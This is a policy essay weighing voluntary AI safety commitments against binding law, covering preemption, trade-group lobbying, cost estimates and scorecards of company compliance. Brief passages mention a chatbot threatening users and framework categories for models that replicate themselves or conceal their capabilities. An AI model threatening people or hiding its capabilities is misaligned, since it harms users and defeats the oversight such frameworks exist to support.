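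If a law would be worth 200 to the public and has a 60% chance of passing, the public's expected benefit is 0.6 × 200 = 120. If a firm's voluntary promise cuts that chance to 30% and is worth 50 without the law, the expected benefit falls to 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 50 = 95. The public loses 25 even though the firm keeps its word. If the promise is worth 100 instead, the expected benefit rises to 130 and everyone gains.

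| | Chance of a law | Firm's expected cost | Public's expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 60% | 60 | 120 |
| Promise worth 50 to the public | 30% | 44 | 95 |
| Promise worth 100 to the public | 30% | 44 | 130 |

The public breaks even when the promise is worth about 86, or 43% of the law's value. The firm has no financial incentive to reach that level, because it saves 16 whether the promise is worth 50 or 100 to the public, provided that both cost the same and put off legislators equally well.

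A promise that left the chance of a law at 60% would raise the firm's expected cost to 68. With these numbers, a selfish firm signs only if it thinks the promise will bring the chance below 50%, or if it expects some other benefit, such as customers' trust. Some AI companies clearly have other reasons to test their models, so the firm in the example, which has none, is a worst case.

Unlike in the simple version of Maxwell and colleagues' model, the public can lose here because the promise cuts the chance of a law by an amount unrelated to the promise's value. That could happen if legislators cared more about a White House ceremony than about what the companies had agreed to. The example also leaves out the cost of campaigning, part of which the public saves, so 95 with no campaign might be better than 120 after an expensive one.

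### Do people really want less law after a promise?

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) directly tested the claim about falling demand in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* Their experiments measured how voters, activists and government officials, all of whom can demand environmental rules, responded to firms' voluntary environmental programs. Audubon, the bird conservation organization, helped them reach the activists.

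Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek stricter government regulation. The results for activists and officials matter most to the critics' case. Voters may pay little attention to a bill on model testing, but the bill is unlikely to get far unless activists push for it and officials take it up.

The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. The White House commitments came fairly close to including every frontier developer in 2023. The result also suggests that a promise reassures people less when some companies conspicuously decline to join.

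Other research suggests the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* reports two studies of whether a change in corporate practice affects public support for a law requiring the same practice. People might conclude that companies are already handling the problem, or they might become aware of it for the first time. The studies found that corporate announcements can increase support for legislation, though the effect depended on people's political views.

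Both findings could be right. An industry-wide program looks like a solution, whereas one company's change of practice may look like proof that the others could do the same. Neither line of research covered what a legislature did afterward, and attitudes to pollution may be a poor guide to attitudes to AI. I think the experiments make the critics' mechanism plausible, but they can't show how long it delays legislation.

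### Who gets to define the problem

A promise can shape a later law even if it doesn't affect demand for that law. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies use safety technology itself to influence regulation. The paper starts from the legal scholar Tim Wu's 2003 distinction between avoiding a law and changing it. Wu's main example of avoidance was file-sharing software, whose designers tried to stay out of reach of copyright law. Firms that wanted to change the law mostly lobbied.

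Yew and Judge think AI companies use technology both to avoid regulation and to change it. As an example of avoidance, they cite Google's 2021 comments on the draft EU AI Act. Google wanted privacy-protecting techniques to have priority and said those techniques would make it hard to show compliance with the draft's rules on datasets.

For changing the law, their main example is the safety framework, with its if-then promises of extra safeguards for more capable models. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land in advance so that a wildfire has nothing left to consume. They describe a loop that goes roughly as follows:

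1. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model becomes dangerous.
2. They also describe the science of testing as "nascent", so it needs more research before anyone writes detailed rules.
3. Companies, universities and government institutes do that research, often with industry money.
4. The research makes the tests look more rigorous, and voluntary frameworks look more adequate.

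In 2023, OpenAI told the US government that risk evaluation was still in its early stages. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, Anthropic called the young state of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Both companies, along with Google and Microsoft, help pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. Yew and Judge note that Britain's AI institute often keeps its test results private, and they fear that such bodies end up reassuring the public about a private system of safety.

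But the two statements about testing don't really contradict each other, because a test can be good enough to justify caution inside one company and still be too immature to write into a statute. Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic's 2023 statement that its framework would not alter current uses of its model Claude. The framework mainly concerned more dangerous models that did not yet exist, so the statement is less damning than it sounds.

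Yew and Judge acknowledge that the technologies may protect people as advertised. Their evidence shows that companies have used safety research to argue against binding rules, but not that any legislature would have acted differently without those arguments.

### Waiting for evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) respond to the argument that the science is too young for regulation. They agree that policy needs evidence, but argue that a very high standard of proof blocks the rules that would produce that evidence.

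Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI systems, while process regulation limits how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Ignorance about an ingredient can be a fair reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label tells people what they are eating. The reporting duty in Biden's executive order was a process rule.

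Casper and colleagues argue that voluntary disclosure is a poor replacement for law because companies choose what to reveal. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat sometimes threatened its users, and Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason to avoid learning too much. Lawyers commonly advise firms not to write down dangers that an opposing attorney could later show to a jury, and firms can follow that advice unless the law requires them to document risks.

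The paper lists 15 process rules, including registration of frontier models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By its count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States had one, a government AI institute. This contrast fits the critics' argument, since the United States had relied most visibly on voluntary commitments. But Congress passes few technology laws of any kind, so the commitments may not explain the gap. The count also predates the state laws on frontier models.

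Casper and colleagues see a familiar pattern in calls to wait before regulating AI. Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change all stressed uncertainty and asked for more research. Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess which of three quotations came from congressional testimony on tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action and a 2024 letter against SB 1047, and the quotations are hard to tell apart. The similarity is a good reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show who is right, because people who honestly lack evidence use the same words. The three researchers themselves warn against drawing conclusions from quotes out of context.

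They answer companies that complain about the burden by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already publicly promised to do even the most demanding things on the list. This makes the promises an argument for a law, which is how supporters of the first-step view expect them to work.

### Replies to the critics

The most important reply is that there may have been no law to replace. Bender, who disliked the 2023 commitments, supposed that the White House wanted them because it could do little else with a split Congress. In the example above, if the law had only a 10% chance of passing and the promise eliminated that chance, the public would still go from an expected 20 to a certain 50.

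The firm, though, would be paying 20 to avoid an expected cost of 10, so it would need another reason to sign. Lyon's article in Regulation explains that government-sponsored voluntary programs, unlike an industry's own schemes, tend to appear when political resistance has made stronger measures impossible, and that officials often attract firms with free technical help and good publicity. A ceremony with the president provides such publicity.

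Lyon also saw a danger in these programs. If an industry expects a voluntary program to follow a bill's defeat, it has more reason to want that defeat and spends more on lobbying against the bill. In 1993, for example, the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax, gave it up by June after fierce opposition, and later that year offered subsidies and voluntary programs. So an industry can be partly responsible for the absence of a law. The reply also applies only to Congress, because the EU was already well on its way to passing the AI Act when the first companies signed.

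Another reply is that the people who welcomed the promises don't seem to have become complacent. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the announcement and asked for enforceable requirements in the same statement (Common Dreams, 2023). Burg and Worcester reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, responded to Trump's order in 2026 by urging Congress to make its reviews mandatory. But these people work on AI policy, and the critics worry more about legislators who would support a bill only if nobody else seemed to be dealing with the problem.

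Promises can also lead to a law sooner by showing that it would be affordable. Lyon gives the example of DuPont, the leading producer of CFCs, refrigerant chemicals that damage the ozone layer. A 1987 treaty required countries to halve production by 1999. In 1988 DuPont volunteered to end its production by that year, and in 1990 governments tightened the treaty to require a full phase-out by 2000. DuPont gained more from the phase-out than any other company because it was ahead in developing substitutes.

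That account depends on a company that profits when its rivals have to follow. Lyon expected in 2003 that American firms with cheap ways of cutting greenhouse gases would have the same effect on climate policy, but Congress has still not passed a national carbon tax or emissions cap. Support for regulation from some firms evidently isn't enough when others have a lot to lose.

### What the substitution view predicts

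If companies use promises to head off laws, we would expect them to promise more when a strict bill looks likely to pass, and to weaken their promises or let them lapse once that threat has passed. A company that mainly wanted safer models would have less reason to change its promises when the politics changed.

If voluntary commitments delay or replace law, we would also expect signatories to resist bills that would make their own promises binding, and legislators or governors who reject a bill to sometimes cite the companies' voluntary work as a reason. Such statements from politicians would be about the best direct evidence available, although politicians may cite voluntary work to excuse a decision they made for other reasons.

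The wording of the laws that do pass is harder to interpret. If a statute requires each developer to write and follow its own safety framework, legislators may have made a voluntary promise binding, or they may have only copied the companies' definition of the problem. Earlier drafts can help distinguish the two. The critics have a good case if a bill began with outside audits or fixed safety standards and lost them after companies objected, but not if legislators never wanted more than the framework.

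The prediction that voluntary commitments delay law is the hardest to test, because nobody can observe when a law would have passed without them. Slow progress on a bill is weak evidence, since legislatures are slow anyway. Stronger evidence would be bills stalling soon after companies made new commitments on the same subject, while bills on subjects without commitments kept moving.

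## The case against early or fragmented binding rules

Many trade groups, investors and free-market scholars see passing bad laws too soon as a bigger risk than delaying good ones. They think voluntary standards and existing law are enough for now, or that any binding rule should be national and light.

Opponents' strongest case against early binding rules starts from the premise that nobody knows yet which tests reliably show that a model is dangerous. They argue that the public has some protection while people find out, because fraud and negligence are unlawful whether or not the culprit uses AI. A company can revise a voluntary standard in weeks, but a legislature may take years to fix a statute, and everyone has to obey it in the meantime. Opponents also argue that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, grow if every state writes its own rules, and don't fall on Chinese developers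 at all.

People who hold this view disagree about how much law they want. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes furthest, arguing that general law on harm, contracts and crime rarely needs changing for a new technology. The Cato Institute favors standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) because they are usually voluntary, and it opposes an "FDA for AI" that could keep a model off the market. Andreessen Horowitz wants the law to punish harmful uses of AI and mostly leave development alone. Two of its staff wrote a 2025 paper on what the Constitution's Commerce Clause means for state AI laws, and Thierer cited it in testimony to Congress.

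The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported a moratorium on state AI rules, according to S&P Global (2025). CCIA wants one national standard, though its chief executive, Matt Schruers, said in December 2026 that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). BSA, by contrast, said in 2023 that enforcing existing laws was "not enough" and asked for new legislation.

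### How trade groups answered Executive Order 14110

BSA (2023) welcomed Biden's order and suggested that Congress require organizations to check high-risk AI systems for bias. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI thanked the administration for its leadership. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI EO Timeline* (2023) called the order a step toward a good framework but objected to its short, overlapping deadlines. The Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw counted as many as 90 separate requests for public comment and feared that businesses would miss some of them, according to Roll Call's *Dueling interests ask if Biden goes too far on AI* (2023).

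In *Biden Releases AI Red Tape Wishlist in New Executive Order*, NetChoice, a trade group for online companies, called Biden's October order a "back-door regulatory scheme" and said many existing regulations already governed AI. The group's members included Amazon, Google and Meta, which had stood with Biden in July.

The fiercest argument was over the reporting duty imposed under the Defense Production Act. In January 2024 the tech lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were all attacking it, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024). On January 26, the Commerce Department sent developers a mandatory survey, and Americans for Prosperity (2024) announced a legal complaint seeking records on why the government had used emergency powers. In March, Chilson (2024) told a House committee that the order imposed burdens Congress had never authorized.

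The Act does let a president demand reports from companies to study whether American industry can support the national defense. Commerce argued in the Federal Register (2024) that makers of aircraft and missile launchers were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and hard to hack. That is a reasonable basis for an occasional survey but a weaker one for permanent quarterly reports, especially since the order mainly concerned AI safety rather than the supply of weapons. Trump revoked the order before any court settled the matter.

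### The fate of the reporting rule

When Commerce proposed making the reports permanent, the main trade groups argued about paperwork. CCIA, the Chamber and the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) sent letters on October 11, 2024, and none disputed the department's legal authority.

The Commerce Department had estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours for each of the 15 companies it expected to cover at most. All three groups said this was too low. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) pointed out that a report would need contributions from engineers, red-teamers, lawyers and the staff who forecast customers' demand for computing, and asked for reports only once a year. In its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024), CCIA also asked for 60 days instead of 30 to answer follow-up questions, and a guarantee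 that nobody could obtain the reports under the Freedom of Information Act.

CCIA and SIIA also objected to collecting the reports by email, reasonably, since the reports would have described how companies protect their most valuable models. Their complaint about hours was weaker, because the official estimate is about eight weeks of one person's time. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, a company would need fewer than two full-time employees.

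SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) also proposed that the government's questions focus more on whether a company had the right safeguards and less on a "pause" in development or deployment. It said outside evaluators usually can't judge whether a model is suitable for release. SIIA may have been right that safeguards usually matter more than pauses, but its proposal would have made it harder for officials to learn whether companies meant to keep their Seoul promise to hold back models they couldn't make safe.

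By revoking the order, Trump withdrew the instruction to write the rule, which was still unfinished. The draft also relied on the Defense Production Act and an older order delegating the Act's powers, so a later president could probably revive the rule. The three trade groups had asked Commerce to loosen the rule rather than drop it, so the 2024 election did more to end it than their letters did.

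### Early rules and the wrong measures

Legislators who regulate a new technology have to guess how it will develop. Dickinson argues that a bad guess can last because amending rules is so slow and legally risky that agencies often stop trying, a problem lawyers call ossification. Early rules can also lock in the technology's early designs.

Compute thresholds are a good example. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that many thresholds would have missed the first "reasoning" models, which gained much of their ability from reinforcement learning after their initial training. These models were plainly at the frontier. Thresholds can also become too broad, because computing gets cheaper and smaller firms eventually cross thresholds that legislators meant for the largest companies.

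Colorado's 2024 AI Act requires "reasonable care" to protect against discrimination by high-risk systems. In February 2026, months before the law was due to take effect, a working group was still renegotiating it, according to Roll Call (2026).

Better design can fix part of this. Biden's order required Commerce to update the thresholds as technology changed. Ball, who favors governing frontier AI, would attach duties to the company instead of the model, so that they cover everything the company builds. A duty to report test results also requires less foresight than a duty to pass a particular test. But the power to update a threshold helps only if somebody uses it, and a House bill introduced in July 2026 still used 10^26 operations, the same threshold as Biden's order nearly three years earlier.

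The claim that existing law is enough has a more serious weakness. Ball imagines AI agents committing 10,000 successful frauds in a day. Fraud is already illegal, but the police would have to investigate each case, while the developer, who could have prevented many of them at once, might have little or no duty to act. Ball still wants courts and police to do most of the enforcement against illegal uses, but he doesn't think they can do all of it.

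### The race with China

The Chamber's 2023 statement began with competition from China. Americans for Prosperity quoted Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, as saying the order would bring "bureaucratic micro-management" just as a global race was beginning. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Trump gave the American lead as his reason for canceling the signing of an AI order in May 2026.

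The argument that rules could delay American developers can appeal even to people who care mainly about safety. If those developers are more careful than their rivals but only a few months ahead, a delay of a few months could leave less careful developers with the most powerful models.

*When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an article on the New York State Senate's website, replies that China has more national AI regulation than the United States and has been catching up anyway. It adds that compliance costs are trivial for trillion-dollar companies. The comparison with China shows that regulation and rapid progress can coexist, but it isn't conclusive, since China might have progressed faster with fewer rules, and many Chinese rules have purposes other than safety.

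Eight weeks of paperwork can't plausibly make a large developer lose its lead, but a license that takes six months could. So could a mandatory government test if the government has too few testers. The China argument is therefore a good objection to slow approval before release but a poor one to reporting requirements, yet trade groups and politicians have used it against both.

### Fifty rulebooks and a $600 billion estimate

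Complying with many different state laws can be expensive. Schruers cited online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they would need to do it. The definition of an AI product may also vary from state to state. He said the cost could be especially heavy for small businesses, which might leave some states.

In *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. He counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, and warned that such laws could slow the adoption of AI "to a crawl".

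The smaller part of the estimate is $39 billion in savings on government contracts. Wagener expected the government to spend $1.3 trillion on professional services over ten years. He took a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI and assumed that preemption would raise adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% saving on that spending.

Wagener gave no evidence for the 20%. The multiplication also works only if another 20 out of every 100 workers start using AI. If 40 out of 100 would have used it anyway, a 20% increase adds only eight, and the saving drops to about $16 billion.

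The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started with a Penn Wharton forecast that AI would raise US output by 1.5% by 2035, or about $660 billion in that year. He phased the gain in from 2026, for a total of about $3.2 trillion over the decade, and assumed the government would collect 17.3% of that total in taxes.

But Penn Wharton was forecasting the effect of AI, and Wagener credited all of it to preemption. His calculation makes sense only if AI would add nothing to the economy while state AI laws remained in force. Wagener didn't believe that, since he wrote that adoption would "slow significantly" without preemption, not stop.

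If Penn Wharton's forecast instead describes the economy without preemption, and preemption would increase AI's gains by Wagener's own 20%, the extra tax revenue would be about $112 billion. Adding his $39 billion for contracts gives $151 billion, a quarter of the published total. If preemption increased adoption and the gains by only 5%, the total would be about $38 billion.

Wagener had published a much lower estimate six months earlier, in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025):

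| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain from using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Assumed rise in adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Savings on contracts | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Extra output from AI over ten years | $1.2 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | up to $269 billion | about $600 billion |

Most of the increase comes from a different way of adding up growth. In May, Wagener counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year. In November, he let the yearly gain build up to $659 billion. The second method is more realistic, but he did not measure in either version how much state laws slow anything down, and he left out any harm the laws might prevent. He also counted all 131 laws, while CFO Dive reported that the most pressing state issues that year were deepfakes and chatbot safety. The $600 billion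 is therefore poor evidence about the cost of safety laws for frontier models.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the same December 2026 panel that states had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments gave Congress examples to build on. Alan Butler of EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections, after which courts could resolve any direct conflicts between state and federal law.

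Cato replies that a federal minimum wouldn't create a national standard, because the state with the most onerous law would set the standard in practice. If so, a company may need only one compliance program, rather than the fifty CCIA describes, because it can follow the strictest law everywhere. But one state's legislators can then set rules for people who never voted for them. Contradictory laws, like those on age verification, also remain a problem. They probably matter more to businesses that sell AI products in every state than to the few frontier developers covered by safety laws.

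### Who benefits from the burden

Fixed compliance requirements burden small firms more than large ones. The 333 hours in Commerce's estimate would be about 3% of a year's work at a company with five employees, and a negligible share at Google. The Washington Times (2024) reported that start-ups had told In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, that they might not survive the burden of Biden's order. A CNBC story republished by Newsio said that Andrew Ng, a cofounder of Google Brain, feared that reporting duties based on model size would hurt open-source developers. The story suggested that tech giants would benefit.

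Some people suspect this is deliberate. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the industry instead of the public. Dickinson argues more generally that a few large companies end up shaping a rule because they care intensely about its details, which the public hardly notices.

The best answer is to exempt small firms. Commerce expected its rule to cover between zero and 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced", because only a company with enormous computing power could reach the threshold. A five-person start-up would have had nothing to report, but its founders might still worry about the rule's effect on the open models that many small firms build on. Omaar (2024), in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule*, argued that the reporting duty could put open-source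 AI at a disadvantage. The exemption could also cover fewer firms over time if nobody raised the threshold.

Ball opposes a central AI regulator, but he doubts part of the argument about regulatory capture. He notes that in recent decades technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. He worries as much about lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies as about technology companies, because they could press a powerful regulator to protect their jobs from AI.

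The trade groups' opposition doesn't disprove the argument that these rules protect large companies, including CCIA's largest members. A rule that costs Google something but costs its smaller rivals more could strengthen Google's position, and Google could still not want it. A well-chosen threshold largely answers the argument, at least for frontier safety rules.

### When a voluntary scheme becomes compulsory

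Some opponents of early regulation also distrust voluntary schemes. When Trump created a voluntary review of new models in June 2026, NetChoice expected him to apply it lightly but feared that under a later president the framework would "not remain voluntary".

A voluntary scheme could become mandatory in practice without a new law. Officials could favor participants when they award contracts, or threaten holdouts with investigations. Courts could also use the scheme as the standard of care in negligence cases. A company that never agreed to the scheme might then have to join it, without the public comment period that normally comes before a regulation.

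The Cato Institute made a related criticism of the 2026 accord. It praised the companies' promises of internal controls and outside audits, and the freedom to choose an auditor without a government license. But it pointed out that the accord spells out what companies must do and hardly mentions the limits on government. Cato asked who decides whether a company's controls are "robust," whether a good audit protects a company from prosecution, and whether officials could punish a breach with a fine or effectively ban a model through export controls.

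Cato feared that the unanswered questions would let officials impose sanctions with little justification, and cited the government's recent conflict with Anthropic as a warning. Smaller and future developers also had no say in an agreement that courts might later use to judge them.

The obvious remedy is a statute that names the enforcing agency, lists the penalties and gives companies a right to appeal. NetChoice has said that a national framework from Congress could remove its concern. Cato's position is harder to maintain, because the flexibility it values in the accord comes partly from leaving things undefined. Cato could, without contradicting itself, ask for a law that limits the government and leaves the companies' duties voluntary, but legislators would probably want something from the companies in exchange. Rejecting the accord would not protect anyone from arbitrary officials either,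 because they can misuse export controls and contracts without it.

### How to tell whether early rules do harm

If this view is right, binding rules should cause visible problems soon after they take effect. Developers would delay models or withhold them from places with strict laws, and legislators would have to amend statutes that covered the wrong systems. Small developers would become less competitive even where the law exempts them. A delayed release alone wouldn't prove much, since companies also delay models for technical and commercial reasons. A model released on time everywhere except in one strict jurisdiction would be better evidence.

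Trade groups' responses when Congress offers a single light national rule would help show whether they are honestly concerned about bad laws or are stalling, as critics suspect. Groups that sincerely want such a rule should support it even if it includes some penalties, while groups that want no rule would find a new objection each time.

Finally, companies would have to keep their promises to follow voluntary standards, even though no law requires it. If they don't, only existing law would protect the public while legislators wait for better evidence.

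## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

The three views of voluntary commitments differ most on what companies do after they sign. The first-step view and the case for relying on voluntary standards both depend on companies keeping their promises. Critics expect companies to do what is cheap or visible to the public and neglect the rest. Which promises companies kept therefore matters, as well as how many.

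### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most detailed check of the 2023 White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators taken from the text and looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each one, which gave 480 yes-or-no scores. They used only material the companies had published by the end of December 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team discussed the rest until it agreed.

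Amazon's score for the range of its red-teaming shows how the method worked:

1. The commitment lists the risks that red-teamers should cover, including self-replication and the use of tools.
2. The researchers found that Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming for safety, security, privacy, veracity and fairness.
3. They found no evidence that Amazon had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use.
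4. Amazon scored 0, the same as Adobe, for which they found no relevant evidence at all.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic scored 1, though Amazon got a point for internal red-teaming under a separate indicator.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

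The date of signing probably matters less than the kind of company. Inflection signed in July but scored only 37%. The other six July signatories, which all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum by the time of the study, averaged 74%. Those six are large companies that build frontier models or invest heavily in them, so the commitments suited them better.

Scores also varied widely between commitments:

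| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and other marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reports on new models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who find flaws | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two figures for model weights, apparently because it gives Palantir zero in one place and full marks in another. The score for watermarks is too high, because companies that made no audio or images automatically got full marks. The eight companies that did make them averaged 84%, still the highest score for any commitment.

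### Cheap promises and hidden ones

Protecting model weights, which is expensive and hidden from outsiders, came last in the table. This is consistent with the critics' view, but a study of public evidence would give a low score to any hidden activity, even if every company were doing it well. Except for the commitment to publish reports, the companies had never promised to disclose how they complied.

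Anthropic, for example, lost a point on limiting access to its model weights because it described tools for controlling access in its policy but did not specify that they restricted access to the weights. Anthropic may well have restricted that access, and a company has good reason not to publish the details of its security.

The promise to publish reports is a fairer test, because a company that published nothing clearly broke it. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to market them. Only five reported safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of the others may have had little to evaluate because their models were far from the frontier, and the commitment let companies withhold dangerous details. Even so, the critics would expect companies to report capabilities more often than safety evaluations.

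The commitment to reward outsiders for finding flaws is another good test, because companies have every reason to advertise a reward that only works if outsiders know about it. Eight companies scored zero on this commitment, and secrecy is unlikely to explain their scores. None of the eight was among the first seven signatories.

Scores can also be too generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. All 16 companies got a point for joining a forum on AI safety because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had signed testing agreements with the institute.

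A more serious problem is that the study has no baseline. It shows what companies were doing in 2024, but not what they would have done without the White House commitments. OpenAI's high score could mean that the commitments changed its conduct, or that it promised what it already planned to do. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories report after six months on what they did for each commitment, partly to make this clearer.

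### The picture in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the closest thing to an update. It covers nine developers, including three from China. Seven outside reviewers graded each company on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

The index grades companies against its reviewers' standards rather than against their own promises, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the index's reviewers share that concern. The facts collected for the index are therefore more useful here than its grades.

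Some of those facts concern the 2023 promises. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats, flaws and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not name the firms or the types of incident. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents. The reviewers also found that almost no company obtained a truly independent review of its safety evaluations.

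These findings suggest that the leading developers have built more of the machinery they promised, while outsiders still can't tell how well it works.

### Who published a safety framework

The main promise from the Seoul summit, to publish a safety framework, was easier to check because it had a deadline: the Paris summit, which opened on February 10, 2025. (The 2026 accord also has deadlines.)

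METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, kept a list called *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. An early 2025 version shows that 11 of the 20 signatories at the time had published a framework. Ten of the 11 were among the original 16 signatories, and xAI's framework was only a draft. IBM had summarized its existing practices without covering severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices. The other seven had published nothing that METR counted: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Nvidia, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

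The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, applied a stricter test nine days after the deadline. It checked whether each of the 16 original signatories had done everything it promised, and found that most had not. Meta failed even though it had published a framework.

Some companies were late to adopt frameworks. xAI replaced its draft in August 2025, and Nvidia had a framework by December, when METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 companies with one. The eight signatories without frameworks included all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had none by mid-2026.

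Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's approach penalizes open models, whose users can add their own safety controls. That may be a fair objection to Mistral's grade, but it doesn't explain why the company never published a document it had promised two years earlier.

This record is still some of the best evidence that a promise can change what companies do. Anthropic and OpenAI had frameworks before Seoul and would probably have kept them anyway. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had none before then and published theirs around the deadline. They may have had other reasons, such as upcoming European rules, but the timing suggests the promise mattered.

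Signing alone is a poor guide to how a company behaves. DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed the Seoul commitments, yet both got higher overall scores than Mistral in the 2026 index. Z.ai, which signed, scored almost exactly the same as Alibaba. The comparison covers only a few companies, and Chinese developers have separate legal duties, but it provides no evidence that signing makes much difference when nobody follows up.

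### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company that promises to publish a safety framework can keep that promise even if the framework is bad. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, most adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds, measures and reduces risks, and how it decides who is responsible.

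Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best practice in the group on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most of the frameworks could therefore be much better if companies adopted practices already in use.

An 18% score doesn't mean that a company broke 82% of its promises, since nobody in Seoul had agreed to meet the standards of a nuclear plant. A few of the criteria do correspond closely to the Seoul text, however:

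- All 12 scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in a way that outsiders could verify. Many used words such as "severe" without describing what would count.
- Most frameworks turned the promise to hold back unsafe models into an option, with phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate".
- Companies did better on procedure. Ten of the 12 scored at least 50% for describing how they would decide whether to go ahead with a model.

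The frameworks are therefore fairly clear about who will hold the meeting and much less clear about what would make them say no.

Some companies may also find it easy to write a strong framework. G42, an Emirati company, scored 90% for promising annual outside audits, compared with OpenAI's 50%. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score came from a company outside the five leading developers. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the leaders could learn from these companies, or that companies with less capable models can make ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out, and both could be true.

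### Promises that change after signing

A company can also keep its promises by rewriting them. The leading developers have revised their frameworks several times since the Paris deadline:

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Drops specific tests for persuasion and allows weaker safeguards if a rival goes without them |
| August 2025 | xAI | Drops a commitment to outside testing of its safeguards |
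| 2025 | Google DeepMind | Makes its danger thresholds vaguer and allows comparisons with rivals' risks |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Removes its pledge to pause development on its own |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Starts rewriting its framework after a security incident |

According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's first revision of its safety framework added categories for models that could replicate themselves or conceal their capabilities. It also stopped specific tests of persuasion, where its recent models had already reached "medium" risk. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company had also loosened an earlier rule against releasing models above medium risk. OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, but would do so cautiously. Digital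 Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* describes the change as a sign of competitive pressure.

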